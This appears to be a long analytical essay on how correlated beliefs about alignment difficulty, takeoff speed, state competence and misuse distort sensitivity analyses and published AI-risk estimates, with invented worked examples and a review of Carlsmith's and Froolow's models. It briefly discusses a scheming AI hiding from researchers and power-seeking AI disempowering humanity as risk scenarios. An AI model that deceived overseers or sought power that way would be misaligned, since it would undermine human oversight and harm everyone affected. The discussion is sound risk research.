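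The camps' beliefs fit Byrnes's pattern better than Lifland's. Byrnes and others who expect a sudden takeoff also tend to think alignment is very hard. Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models on a smooth path to superintelligence, and they are usually less pessimistic. But the simple-core argument explains a difference between worldviews, and Lifland's argument could still hold within the mainstream one, where progress comes from large amounts of research and the open question is how much each unit of research achieves. The numerical example above has this structure, with a positive correlation across the camps and a negative one within each.

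Greenblatt's reply also mentioned a correlation between people's beliefs, which can mislead here. As worded, the comment links the belief that alignment is hard with the belief that takeoff will be slow. That would support Lifland, but Greenblatt listed it as a reason for doubt, so "slow" may be a slip for "fast". Either way, the correlation adds little to an argument about returns to labour unless those people have a good reason for their beliefs.

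Lifland's argument holds only if alignment research benefits from the same things as capabilities research. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the two may be quite similar by the time AI can do both. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Shah notes that Google DeepMind's paper on its approach to safety contains a related assumption, that faster AI-driven safety work could match faster AI-driven progress in capabilities. Shah stresses that this is a background assumption and not the company's plan.

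In the comments under Raemon's post, Greenblatt asked Shah to imagine a 10 percent chance that safety research goes badly wrong while capabilities research continues, and a 10 percent chance of the reverse. Shah thought it very unlikely that exactly one would fail so often, unless the problems differ in some important way. Greenblatt suggested that they differ because a scheming AI tries to avoid detection, so researchers who study scheming get poor feedback about whether their methods work. Shah accepted this for research that directly studies the causes of scheming, but argued that much other alignment work doesn't need a real schemer. Lifland's link becomes weaker the more often one kind of research can fail without the other.

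Part of the confusion comes from the word "hard". Greenblatt and Lifland meant the total amount of work that alignment needs. In everyday speech, a task is also hard if the deadline is tight, and in that sense a fast takeoff makes alignment harder whatever the returns to labour are. The *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* describes an especially bad version, in which progress accelerates just as existing alignment techniques stop working. An analyst who includes the deadline in alignment difficulty, and then also links alignment difficulty to takeoff speed, counts the deadline twice.

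### Temperament, peers, professions and long arguments

General pessimism could make someone expect bad news on every question. Even a moderate effect could produce a link in Field's diagram. If pessimism correlated at 0.5 with each of two otherwise unconnected beliefs, the beliefs would correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the minimum for a link. The forecasting tournament partly supports this explanation, since people who were more worried about AI were also more worried about biological and nuclear risks. But pessimism fits other results badly. Safety researchers in Field's survey were the most confident that existing methods can produce AGI, whereas a generally gloomy person might expect AI research to disappoint. Researchers could test the explanation by asking the same people about unrelated dangers, such as asteroids, and checking how much of the link between their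 AI beliefs remains after allowing for those answers.

People may also adopt beliefs from colleagues they respect. This can be sensible, but it means a hundred people who agree may provide much less evidence than a hundred who formed their opinions independently. If the errors in their estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the average of all hundred is about as reliable as the average of five independent estimates (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8).

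The comments under Raemon's post show signs of social pressure. Drake Thomas admits to mentioning some points mainly to avoid being dismissed as part of the "Bad Tribe Outgroup". But Thomas also describes arguing against the prevailing view in each setting, stressing the danger when talking to people who simply find AI exciting and the chance of survival when talking to LessWrong readers. Others on the forum openly disagree with its best-known figures. Neel Nanda, for example, considers a 98 percent risk of death from superintelligence unreasonably confident, but finds a risk above 20 percent easy to defend. In the adversarial collaboration, both camps thought that a change of mind among their own peers would be informative. This could reflect deference, or a reasonable belief that their peers would have found good evidence. Deference therefore probably explains why some people share a general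 outlook, but it doesn't easily explain their detailed and often conflicting estimates.

Selection into professions, by contrast, can make beliefs correlate in a sample without changing anyone's beliefs. People who already think alignment is hard and urgent are more likely to become safety researchers, so a sample with many safety researchers will contain many people who hold both beliefs. Field's sample shows the problem on a small scale, since most of its safety researchers came from one fellowship. But selection can also hide a link or reverse it. Suppose that belief in hard alignment and belief in fast takeoff are independent in the population, that half the population holds each, and that people enter the profession if they hold at least one. A third of the profession then holds both beliefs, a third only the first and a third only the second, so the two beliefs correlate at −0.5 within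 the profession. Outside AI safety, selection looks less important, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the professions on their expert panel.

People also differ in how far they trust long chains of reasoning. Suppose two readers consider an argument with five steps. One gives each step a 90 percent chance of being right given the steps before it, and the other gives each 70 percent. The first reader then gives the whole argument a 59 percent chance of being right, and the second gives it 17 percent. If the arguments for a fast takeoff and for hard alignment both have many steps, the first reader will tend to accept both and the second will tend to reject both, even if the two arguments have nothing in common.

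Nanda is a good example of the second reader. When Raemon asked which part of the book's argument was wrong, Nanda answered that "no specific one is my true objection" and that the whole question seemed too complicated to justify such confidence without much more data. This explanation also fits the finding that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about short-run AI progress, where there are data, and disagreed about extinction, where they had to rely on arguments. It seems to me the best supported of the four explanations, though no study has measured people's trust in long arguments and compared it with their beliefs about AI.

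### Why a correct model would also produce clusters

None of this shows that the clusters are just social habits, because people who understand how something works will also hold beliefs that go together. A doctor who suspects measles expects both a fever and a rash, while a doctor who suspects a sprained ankle expects neither. If doctors disagreed about which of these a patient had, their expectations about fever and rash would correlate strongly, because they know that measles causes both.

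The doctors agree about what measles does and disagree only about whether the patient has it. If they had also agreed on the diagnosis, their expectations wouldn't have varied enough to correlate. The AI equivalent would be a worried and an unworried researcher who both accept that a simple core to intelligence would mean a fast takeoff and hard alignment, but disagree about whether there is one. A third person could then use the claim they both accept without sharing either researcher's view on whether the core exists.

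Researchers could check this by also asking everyone how likely hard alignment is if takeoff is fast, and how likely it is if takeoff is slow. If both camps gave similar answers, with a clear gap between the fast and slow cases, the link would probably reflect a shared understanding of AI. Temperament, peers or selection would better explain the clusters if most people saw no gap. Lifland and Greenblatt's exchange suggests that well-informed people may instead see a link but disagree on its direction.

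### Should faster AI progress change beliefs about alignment?

A result from November 2026 shows why the explanation matters. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's measurements of public AI models' time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes humans. In METR's original chart this length doubled every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says some abilities are still improving exponentially in the updated version. Earlier that month METR had also estimated that benchmark progress at Anthropic had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI itself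 probably drove much of this gain, but has no decisive evidence.

The trend in time horizons seems to describe the tests well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. There is more dispute about what the trend means for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its internal work.

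Even if the speed carries over to real work, it is only indirect evidence about takeoff, meaning what happens after AI reaches roughly human level. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responded to the Anthropic estimate by moving strongly towards an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI then improves itself faster and faster. AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

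Now suppose the news raises someone's credence in a fast takeoff from 50 to 65 percent and gives them no other information about alignment. If they think the chance of hard alignment is 70 percent with a fast takeoff and 40 percent with a slow one, their credence in hard alignment should rise from 55 to 59.5 percent. If they agree with Lifland and swap the two figures, it should fall from 55 to 50.5 percent. If they see no link, it should not change.

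The news could also change which camp they trust. Suppose someone trusts the worried and unworried camps from the earlier example equally. Those camps give hard alignment a 70 and a 30 percent chance, so this person's credence in it is 50 percent. If the worried camp had given progress this fast a 60 percent chance and the unworried camp 30 percent, the person should now put two-thirds of their trust in the worried camp, which would raise their credence in hard alignment to about 57 percent. That is reasonable if the worried camp's beliefs about speed and alignment come from the same model of AI, because the fast progress is evidence for that model. If the camp holds those beliefs together because of temperament or peers, being right about speed is very little evidence of being right about alignment, and the person shouldn't raise their credence in hard alignment on that basis.

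METR's result is little evidence for Byrnes's model in particular, because Byrnes predicts a sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI and METR tested existing language models. If language models keep improving until they can do everything people can, that would be evidence against Byrnes's claim that they lack the core of intelligence, and would weaken this reason for expecting alignment to be hard.

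METR's tests also included tasks that call for judgement, which bear more directly on Lifland's argument. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research involves a lot of work like this, so AI may currently speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. The results make it less likely that alignment work will be finished in time, though they don't show that alignment needs more work in total.

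METR's finding should change a person's view of takeoff speed moderately and their view of how much work alignment needs very little. They can still become more worried about misalignment, because there may be less time to do that work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) started from the Anthropic estimate and concluded that if AI starts to improve itself this soon, "one would expect it to go quite poorly". The shorter deadline justifies some of that pessimism, but the rest needs a separate argument that alignment is hard.

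The behaviour of the new models is better evidence about alignment than their speed. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Liron was surprised that a new version of Anthropic's coding tool had become so capable while remaining friendly and accepting correction, and asked Byrnes how this should affect estimates of doom. METR's chart shows the capability but not the behaviour. But good behaviour is also weak evidence if a capable system can hide its goals, and a person's view on whether it can is already part of their worldview.

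## How does changing one linked belief at a time mislead?

An analyst who changes linked beliefs one at a time may find that the same risk ranks as the largest in every run, even though a different risk is larger on average. A small worked example shows how this happens. Its formulas and numbers are all invented, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

### An invented ranking that passes the usual test

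The example turns the four beliefs into probabilities. "Hard" is the chance that alignment is hard, and "fast" is the chance that takeoff is fast. "Fail" is the chance that states fail to prevent a catastrophe, so a high value means low state competence. "Misuse potential" is the chance that AI gives malicious people the means to cause a catastrophe if no state stops them.

| Parameter | Low | Central | High |
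|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fail | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Misuse potential | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Three formulas turn these values into risks:

misalignment risk = hard × fast × fail

misuse risk = misuse potential × fail

concentration risk = (1 − hard) × fast × 0.15

A misalignment catastrophe therefore happens only if alignment is hard, takeoff is fast and states fail. The third formula uses 1 − hard because a small group needs AI that obeys it. The 0.15 is the chance that a group with obedient AI succeeds if takeoff is fast. The formula leaves out state competence because its effect on this risk is unclear.

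The example also assumes that the three catastrophes would be equally bad and that money reduces each risk equally easily, so the most probable catastrophe is the first priority. One-way analysis takes nine runs.

| Run | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All central | 0.0360 | 0.0640 | 0.0315 |
| Hard = 0.1 | 0.0120 | 0.0640 | 0.0405 |
| Hard = 0.5 | 0.0600 | 0.0640 | 0.0225 |
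| Fast = 0.1 | 0.0120 | 0.0640 | 0.0105 |
| Fast = 0.5 | 0.0600 | 0.0640 | 0.0525 |
| Fail = 0.2 | 0.0180 | 0.0320 | 0.0315 |
| Fail = 0.6 | 0.0540 | 0.0960 | 0.0315 |
| Misuse potential = 0.10 | 0.0360 | 0.0400 | 0.0315 |
| Misuse potential = 0.22 | 0.0360 | 0.0880 | 0.0315 |

Misuse ranks first in all nine, though some of the margins are small. When states are competent, for example, misuse leads power concentration by only 0.0005. An analyst who checks only whether any single change reverses the order will find that none does, and the ranking will look robust.

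### Two worldviews that reverse the ranking

Now suppose someone thinks that hard alignment, fast takeoff and state failure go together. They give a 50 percent chance to a worried worldview, in which all three parameters have their high values, and a 50 percent chance to an unworried one, in which all three have their low values. Misuse potential stays at 0.16 in both.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
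|---|---|---|---|
| Worried: all three high | 0.150 | 0.096 | 0.0375 |
| Unworried: all three low | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.0135 |
| Average | 0.076 | 0.064 | 0.0255 |

Misalignment now comes first, although the only change is which values occur together. The average of every parameter is the same as before. Hard alignment, for example, has a chance of 0.5 in one worldview and 0.1 in the other, which averages to the old central value of 0.3. If a survey asked this person for a best guess on each parameter, the answers would match the central column of the first table.

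The worried worldview contributes 0.075 of the 0.076 average misalignment risk. In the unworried worldview, misalignment is by far the smallest of the three risks. So this person ranks misalignment first only because they think there is a one in two chance that it is very large.

### Why links change the average of a product

The reversal follows from a standard formula for the average of two quantities multiplied together:

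E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

Cov is again the covariance, which is zero if X and Y are independent. The average of the product then equals the product of the averages. If X and Y are positively linked, the average of the product is higher, because multiplying two high values together raises the average more than multiplying two low values lowers it.

Hard alignment and fast takeoff each average 0.3 across the two worldviews, and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. But their product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in one worldview and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the other, which averages to 0.13. The extra 0.04 is the covariance.

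Multiplying 0.13, the average product of hard and fast, by the average chance of state failure, 0.4, gives 0.052. But that product is also high when states are likely to fail, so a covariance of 0.024 brings the total to 0.076. Zhu and colleagues derive a general version of this calculation, which adds covariance terms to the central result for any smooth model with linked inputs.

Misuse risk doesn't change, because misuse potential is fixed and so can't vary together with state failure. Concentration risk falls from 0.0315 to 0.0255 because it depends on alignment being easy, and in this example easy alignment usually comes with a slow takeoff.

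The central run gives the wrong average here only because the three parameters are linked. If they were independent, and each equally likely to be high or low, multiplying them would give an average misalignment risk of 0.036, the same as in the central run.

### How easily the reversal disappears

Small changes to the assumed links restore the old ranking or produce a new one. The table shows each risk's average under five assumptions, with every parameter's average unchanged.

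| Assumption about the links | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters are independent | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.0315 |
| Hard, fast and fail rise together | 0.076 | 0.064 | 0.0255 |
| Misuse potential rises with them too | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.0255 |
| Only hard and fast rise together | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.0255 |
| Hard alignment goes with slow takeoff, and fail stays at 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.0375 |

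The third row matters because a worried person may well expect AI to be very useful to attackers. If misuse potential is 0.22 in the worried worldview and 0.10 in the unworried one, misuse risk gains its own covariance and ties exactly with misalignment. An analyst who bundles three of the four beliefs and forgets the fourth would favour misalignment over misuse for no good reason.

The fourth row links only alignment difficulty and takeoff speed, the one pair of beliefs with much evidence of a link. Even at full strength, this link doesn't put misalignment first. The reversal also requires state failure to be linked to the other two, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

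In the last row the link is negative, as it would be if low returns to research made takeoff slow and alignment hard. Misalignment risk falls to 0.020 in both worldviews, because whenever one of its causes is likely, the other is unlikely. Power concentration now ranks above misalignment because easy alignment and fast takeoff occur together, though misuse still ranks first.

The strength of the links matters as well as their direction. Suppose the person gives a probability w to the beliefs moving together as in the second row, and 1 − w to their being independent. Misalignment risk then averages 0.036 + 0.04w, which exceeds 0.064 only if w is more than 0.7. In this example w is also the correlation between each pair of beliefs, so the reversal needs correlations above 0.7. At 0.25, the minimum for a link in Field's diagram, misalignment risk would be only 0.046. (The comparison is loose,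 because Field measured correlations between people and this calculation needs the links within one person's credences.)

The worldviews don't have to be equally likely either. With the bundles from the second row, misalignment ranks first for anyone who gives the worried worldview more than about a 36 percent chance, and misuse ranks first for anyone who gives it less. But any weighting other than 50 percent also changes the average of each belief, so the links between beliefs then explain only part of the result.

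### False robustness

A ranking is falsely robust if it holds in the analyst's test but would change under other reasonable assumptions. In the invented example, misuse ranks first in all nine runs of the one-way analysis. Across all 81 combinations of low, central and high values, it ranks first in 54, while misalignment ranks first in 14 and power concentration in 13.

Tornado diagrams can mislead even when the inputs are independent. In *Direction of impact for explainable risk assessment modeling*, Borgonovo, Baucells and colleagues (2025) point out that these diagrams often rely on a hidden assumption that the result only rises, or only falls, as an input increases. Their example is the Ishigami function, a common test case with three inputs and a wavy output. Moving any one input alone from zero to either end of its range returns the output to its starting value, so the diagram has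 no bars, even though the output varies a great deal when all three inputs move freely.

Borgonovo and colleagues then chose less extreme end points. Bars appeared for the first two inputs but not for the third, because the formula multiplies the third input's effect by a quantity that is zero at the starting point. Similarly, if the central chance of a fast takeoff in the AI example were zero, changing alignment difficulty by any amount would have no effect on misalignment risk.

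The best-known criticism of one-way analysis is geometric. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) offered the argument about the ball inside the cube as a proof that the method explores the space of inputs inefficiently. They hoped it would be "a convincing and possibly definitive argument". Saltelli (2016) later compared the result of one-way analysis on a model with ten parameters to "a state of total blindness" about how the model behaves.

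Even the ball overstates how much of the cube the analyst explores because, as Saltelli and colleagues note, the tested points lie only on a cross through its centre. The shape formed by joining the ends of the cross with straight lines fills a sixth of the cube for three parameters, and 1/24 of the cube's four-dimensional equivalent for four. With four parameters, a corner, such as the worried or unworried bundle, is twice as far from the centre as the farthest point the analyst tests.

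But the geometric argument gives every part of the space equal weight, including combinations that hardly anyone believes. It also can't show that anything surprising happens in the untested region. "Total blindness" is too strong a description of the invented example, because several one-way runs came within 0.004 of a different ranking, which gave a careful reader some warning.

### Impossible combinations

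One-way analysis can also test combinations of assumptions that are impossible. Suppose an analyst's central forecast is a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. Raising the first number to 60 percent and leaving the second alone would make AGI more likely by 2030 than by 2040, which is impossible because if AGI arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2040.

Beliefs about AI rarely contradict each other so directly, so the usual problem is an implausible combination rather than an impossible one. A person who accepts only the two worldviews has ruled out the assumptions in all nine one-way runs, including the central run. They think the chance of hard alignment is either 0.5, with a fast takeoff likely and states likely to fail, or 0.1, with neither likely. A run that sets this chance to 0.5 and leaves the other two at their central values matches neither worldview.

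Assuming independence in a fuller analysis produces a similar error. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, argues that independence is "a substantive modeling assumption" and shouldn't be a convenient default. An analyst who assumes it without good grounds may give weight to implausible combinations and leave out plausible ones. For example, if two benefits of a treatment tend to occur together, assuming independence underestimates both the chance that a patient gets the two benefits and the chance that they get neither.

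How much this matters depends on the model. Iskandar tried eleven assumptions about how the inputs are linked in a model that helps officials decide how many animals to test before an imported herd passes inspection. Because the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak were known only roughly, Iskandar calculated ranges instead of single answers. The lower end of the range for the median loss was about 0.308 million under every assumption. The upper limit on the chance of a loss above 3 million was 47.7 percent when all the inputs were independent. It rose to 52.5 percent when Iskandar allowed any link between the disease inputs and the accuracy of the test, and fell to about 46 percent under some milder assumptions. So the links mainly affected the results for large losses, where they shifted the upper limit by only a few percentage points.

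### Misjudged importance

People often use one-way analysis to decide which belief deserves more research. This can go wrong because changing a number in a model is different from learning that the number is right. In the nine runs, raising the chance of hard alignment to 0.5 lifts misalignment risk to 0.060, still just below misuse risk. But if someone who accepts the two worldviews learned that 0.5 was correct, they would know that the worried worldview was right. They would then increase their estimates for takeoff and state failure too, which would raise misalignment risk to 0.150.

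A negative link has the opposite effect. If hard alignment always goes with slow takeoff, misalignment risk is 0.020 whether alignment is hard or easy, but one-way analysis shows it changing fivefold, from 0.012 to 0.060.

State competence is the most misleading case. Misalignment and misuse risk are both multiplied by the chance that states fail, so in any single run misalignment is larger only if hard × fast is greater than misuse potential. Changing state failure alone can never swap the two, and its bar in a tornado diagram of the gap between them is the shortest of the four. But misuse would have stayed first on average if state failure weren't linked to the other two beliefs. An analyst who excluded state competence from further study because of its short bar would have missed the belief that decides the ranking.

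Links can distort importance even when a model only adds its inputs. Da Veiga, Wahl and Gamboa (2008), in *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs*, give the example

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃,

where the third input varies slightly more than the others and has a correlation of −0.8 with the second. They measure an input's importance by how much of the variance in Y would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input's value. An analyst who ignores the correlation gets 29 percent for each of the first two inputs and 42 percent for the third, and so would study the third. The correct figures are 66 percent, 0.1 percent and 11 percent. The second and third inputs mostly cancel each other out, so the first is much the most useful one to study.

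Ignoring a link can also hide an input that matters. *Global sensitivity analysis in probabilistic graphical models* (2021) describes a network of 15 inputs, some of which affected the output largely through their links with other inputs. When the researchers deleted the links, those inputs appeared much less influential, and an analyst would have overlooked them.

Ignoring links between parameters can distort estimates of what further research is worth. Alarid-Escudero, Knudsen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and Valuation of the Uncertainty of Calibrated Parameters*, studied a model of bowel cancer screening in which two parameters had a correlation of −0.958. They estimated that removing all uncertainty about the parameters would be worth $653 to a decision maker with the correlations included and $809 without them, so ignoring the links overstated the value of further research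 by about a quarter. A funder of AI research could make the same mistake, though nobody could say in advance whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

### When changing one belief at a time is sound

One-way analysis works well for additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each parameter. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however closely the parameters are linked, so the central run gives the right average. The effects of single changes also add up. In the toy formula from Qian and Mahdi, Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, increasing both X₁ and X₄ by 10 percent from 0.1 raises Y by 10.08 percent, the total of their individual effects. Because X₂ and X₃ are multiplied together, increasing both raises Y by 1.75 percent, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

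*A patient costing analysis of Lesotho's cervical cancer screening program* is a suitable use of changing one input at a time. The researchers raised and lowered each category of cost by 20 percent in turn. They acknowledged that this ignores correlations, but because the total is a sum of separate costs, a reader can work out without another run that raising every category by 20 percent would raise the total by 20 percent.

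A reader does have to do the adding. Suppose misuse leads misalignment by 10 points in an additive scoring system, and moving any one of four beliefs would narrow the gap by 4 points. No single change reverses the order, but moving three of the beliefs together does. Links also affect how uncertain an additive result is. Zhu and colleagues analyse the model y = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs. The variance of y is

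9 + 4ρ₁₂ + 8ρ₁₃ + 4ρ₂₃,

where each ρ is the correlation between two inputs. It is 9 if the inputs are independent and 25 if they are perfectly correlated, although the average doesn't change. So an analyst can trust the central result of an additive model and still badly underestimate how far off it might be.

Models that only multiply their inputs are almost as easy to read. In the invented example, moving from the central to the high value multiplies misalignment risk by 5/3 for hard alignment, by 5/3 for fast takeoff and by 1.5 for state failure. Multiplying 0.036 by all three gives 0.150, the result for the worried worldview. A reader can therefore calculate the result for either worldview from the one-way table, but the table doesn't show how likely each combination is.

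Changing one belief at a time is also safe when the links are weak or the ranges are narrow. Covariance depends on how far both parameters can move, so halving the ranges of two linked parameters cuts their covariance to a quarter. If hard, fast and fail each varied by only 0.1 around their central values, misalignment risk would average 0.046 even with perfect links, and misuse would still rank first.

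In a model of how drugs slow tumour growth, correlations between parameters also made little difference when the parameters' ranges were narrow. *A two-stages global sensitivity analysis by using the δ sensitivity index* reports 95 percent intervals for one of the model's outputs, a concentration, with and without the correlations. When the parameters were fairly certain, the interval was 2.82 to 6.15 nanograms per millilitre with correlations and 2.75 to 6.33 without. When they were very uncertain, it was 1.94 to 10.06 with correlations and 0.90 to 20.37 without. People's estimates of alignment difficulty and takeoff speed cover very wide ranges, so analysts of AI risk can seldom justify ignoring links between assumptions on the grounds that the ranges are narrow.

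One-way analysis is also the right choice when an analyst could be wrong about one assumption alone. The analyst may have copied a figure incorrectly, or may rely on a single experiment about whether AI helps novices make biological weapons. If that experiment turns out to be flawed, the analyst has reason to change only misuse potential.

The same goes for actions that affect only one parameter. Training regulators could make states less likely to fail without making alignment any easier, even if people who trust governments also tend to think alignment is easy. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* (Glynn, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) recommends one-way analysis for a similar question, namely which inputs to a health model matter most when adapting it to show how results differ between social groups. The method suits this task because it separates how much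 an input can change the result from how uncertain the input is. In the paper's breast cancer example, one parameter accounted for 46.3 percent of the total variation. The paper uses a different method to decide which figures to update with new evidence, because one-way analysis ignores the joint uncertainty in the parameters.

Glynn and colleagues add that, while changing the parameter of interest, the analyst can either hold the others at their expected values or let them vary together. The choice matters in the invented example. Suppose a programme halves the chance that states fail. With everything else at its central value, this lowers misalignment risk by 0.018 and misuse risk by 0.032, or 0.050 in total. Averaged over the worried and unworried worldviews, it lowers misalignment risk by 0.038 and misuse risk by 0.032, or 0.070 in total. The programme changes only one belief in both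 calculations, but the total reduction is 40 percent larger in the second because states are most likely to fail in the worlds where alignment is hard and takeoff is fast.

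## How much did linked beliefs matter in published estimates of AI risk?

In the invented example, linking three beliefs roughly doubled the risk of misalignment. Published estimates of that risk also multiply several probabilities, so links between those probabilities could distort the estimates in the same way. Survey answers show roughly how large the distortion was for one estimate.

### Carlsmith's six steps

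In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith divided the path to a catastrophe before 2070 into six steps. The report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve. It predates ChatGPT by more than a year, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

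| Step | Chance, if all earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways nobody intended, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
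| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith gave as about 5 percent.

Each probability assumes all the earlier steps have happened. For example, Carlsmith thought step 4 fairly likely partly because, if step 3 has happened, companies are probably building systems that are dangerous but tempting to use. Multiplying these conditional probabilities is correct however closely the steps are linked, because each probability already reflects the links.

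But the person making the estimate has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith warns that this is difficult to do properly, and that people may treat the steps as less correlated than they are. Suppose someone thinks step 4 has a 65 percent chance if step 3 happens and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't, which makes their overall chance for step 4 38 percent. If they enter 38 percent in the table by mistake, instead of 65, the final estimate falls from 5.1 to 3.0 percent.

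Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the steps, and the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Changing one step at a time could not have reached the top of that range. Raising step 3 or step 5 to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged gives only 12.8 percent. If all six steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 86 percent to reach 40 percent overall, so a person has to be pessimistic about nearly every step. Carlsmith found that drawing values for each step at random narrowed the range a little, but noted that this missed some correlations.

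By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10 percent. Carlsmith doesn't seem to have published new probabilities for the steps, so it is unclear whether one belief changed or many. Doubling the probability of step 3 would be enough, but so would multiplying each of the first five probabilities by about 1.15. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 and, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, reports being "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than is typical at the company.

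### Forecasts that mix several people's answers

Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) applied a method from astronomy to a version of Carlsmith's model. Froolow, a health economist, wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. The fund itself estimated a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming that somebody builds AGI.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong and two similar websites, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow dropped Carlsmith's first step because AGI was a premise of the contest, and added a step in which nobody deliberately uses AGI to cause a catastrophe, because the contest covered only out-of-control AI. Froolow averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the six averages, which gave 18.7 percent.

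The essay's main result came from a different calculation, which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no aliens. For each of the six questions, a computer separately picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the six answers to make one synthetic forecast. Froolow generated 5,000 of these. If everyone answers every question, about two in three forecasts combine answers from six different people, and the chance that all six answers come from the same person is less than one in 100 million.

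About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3 percent, while about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. Many forecasts were low because one low answer makes the product small, and a high answer can't make up for it. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent doesn't raise the product.

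### Why the two averages differ

Froolow's headline estimate of 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds, while the simple mean of the same forecasts was about 9.6 percent. To calculate a geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

The simple mean of a 0.1 percent forecast and a 50 percent forecast is about 25 percent. Their odds are about 0.001 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is the square root of their product, about 0.032, which corresponds to a probability of about 3 percent. If the lower forecast were 0.01 percent, the simple mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 1 percent. Froolow's method produces many very small forecasts, so the geometric mean is low.

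The simple mean is the right way to average Froolow's synthetic forecasts, because Froolow treated them as worlds we might live in. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 50 percent should put the probability of catastrophe at about 25 percent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds for a different task, combining different people's opinions. Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Froolow's use of the geometric mean for this reason. Froolow defended it only mildly, and replied that the spread of the forecasts mattered more than any average.

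The simple mean also shows that uncertainty about the steps did not by itself lower the estimated risk. One reader pointed out that, with enough independent draws, the simple mean of the synthetic forecasts should equal the product of the simple means for the six questions. Froolow calculated that product as 9.74 percent, close to the 9.6 percent from the 5,000 forecasts. The earlier figure of 18.7 percent was higher because Froolow had used the geometric mean of odds for each question, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100 percent.

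### Keeping each person's answers together

Drawing the answers independently assumes that a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. In another example from the forum, one person gives every step a 10 percent chance and another gives every step 99 percent. Their overall risk estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If a computer draws each step's answer independently from the two people, each step averages 54.5 percent, and the average synthetic forecast is only 2.6 percent.

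A commenter suggested testing Froolow's survey by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the synthetic forecasts. Froolow did the calculation.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across people | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together, instead of drawing them independently, raises the geometric mean of odds by about 44 percent and the simple mean by about 80 percent. The geometric mean changes less because it averages logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and links between answers don't change the average of a sum. A geometric mean of probabilities wouldn't change at all, but the geometric mean of odds does, mainly because of forecasts of very high risk. Froolow used the geometric mean of odds for the headline estimate, so the headline was less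 likely to reveal a problem with independent draws than a simple mean would have been.

Part of the difference may come from questions that some respondents skipped. The synthetic method draws only from the answers respondents gave. If the other calculation left a skipped step out of a respondent's product, the effect was the same as giving that step a probability of 100 percent, which would make the 2.3 and 17.3 percent figures too high.

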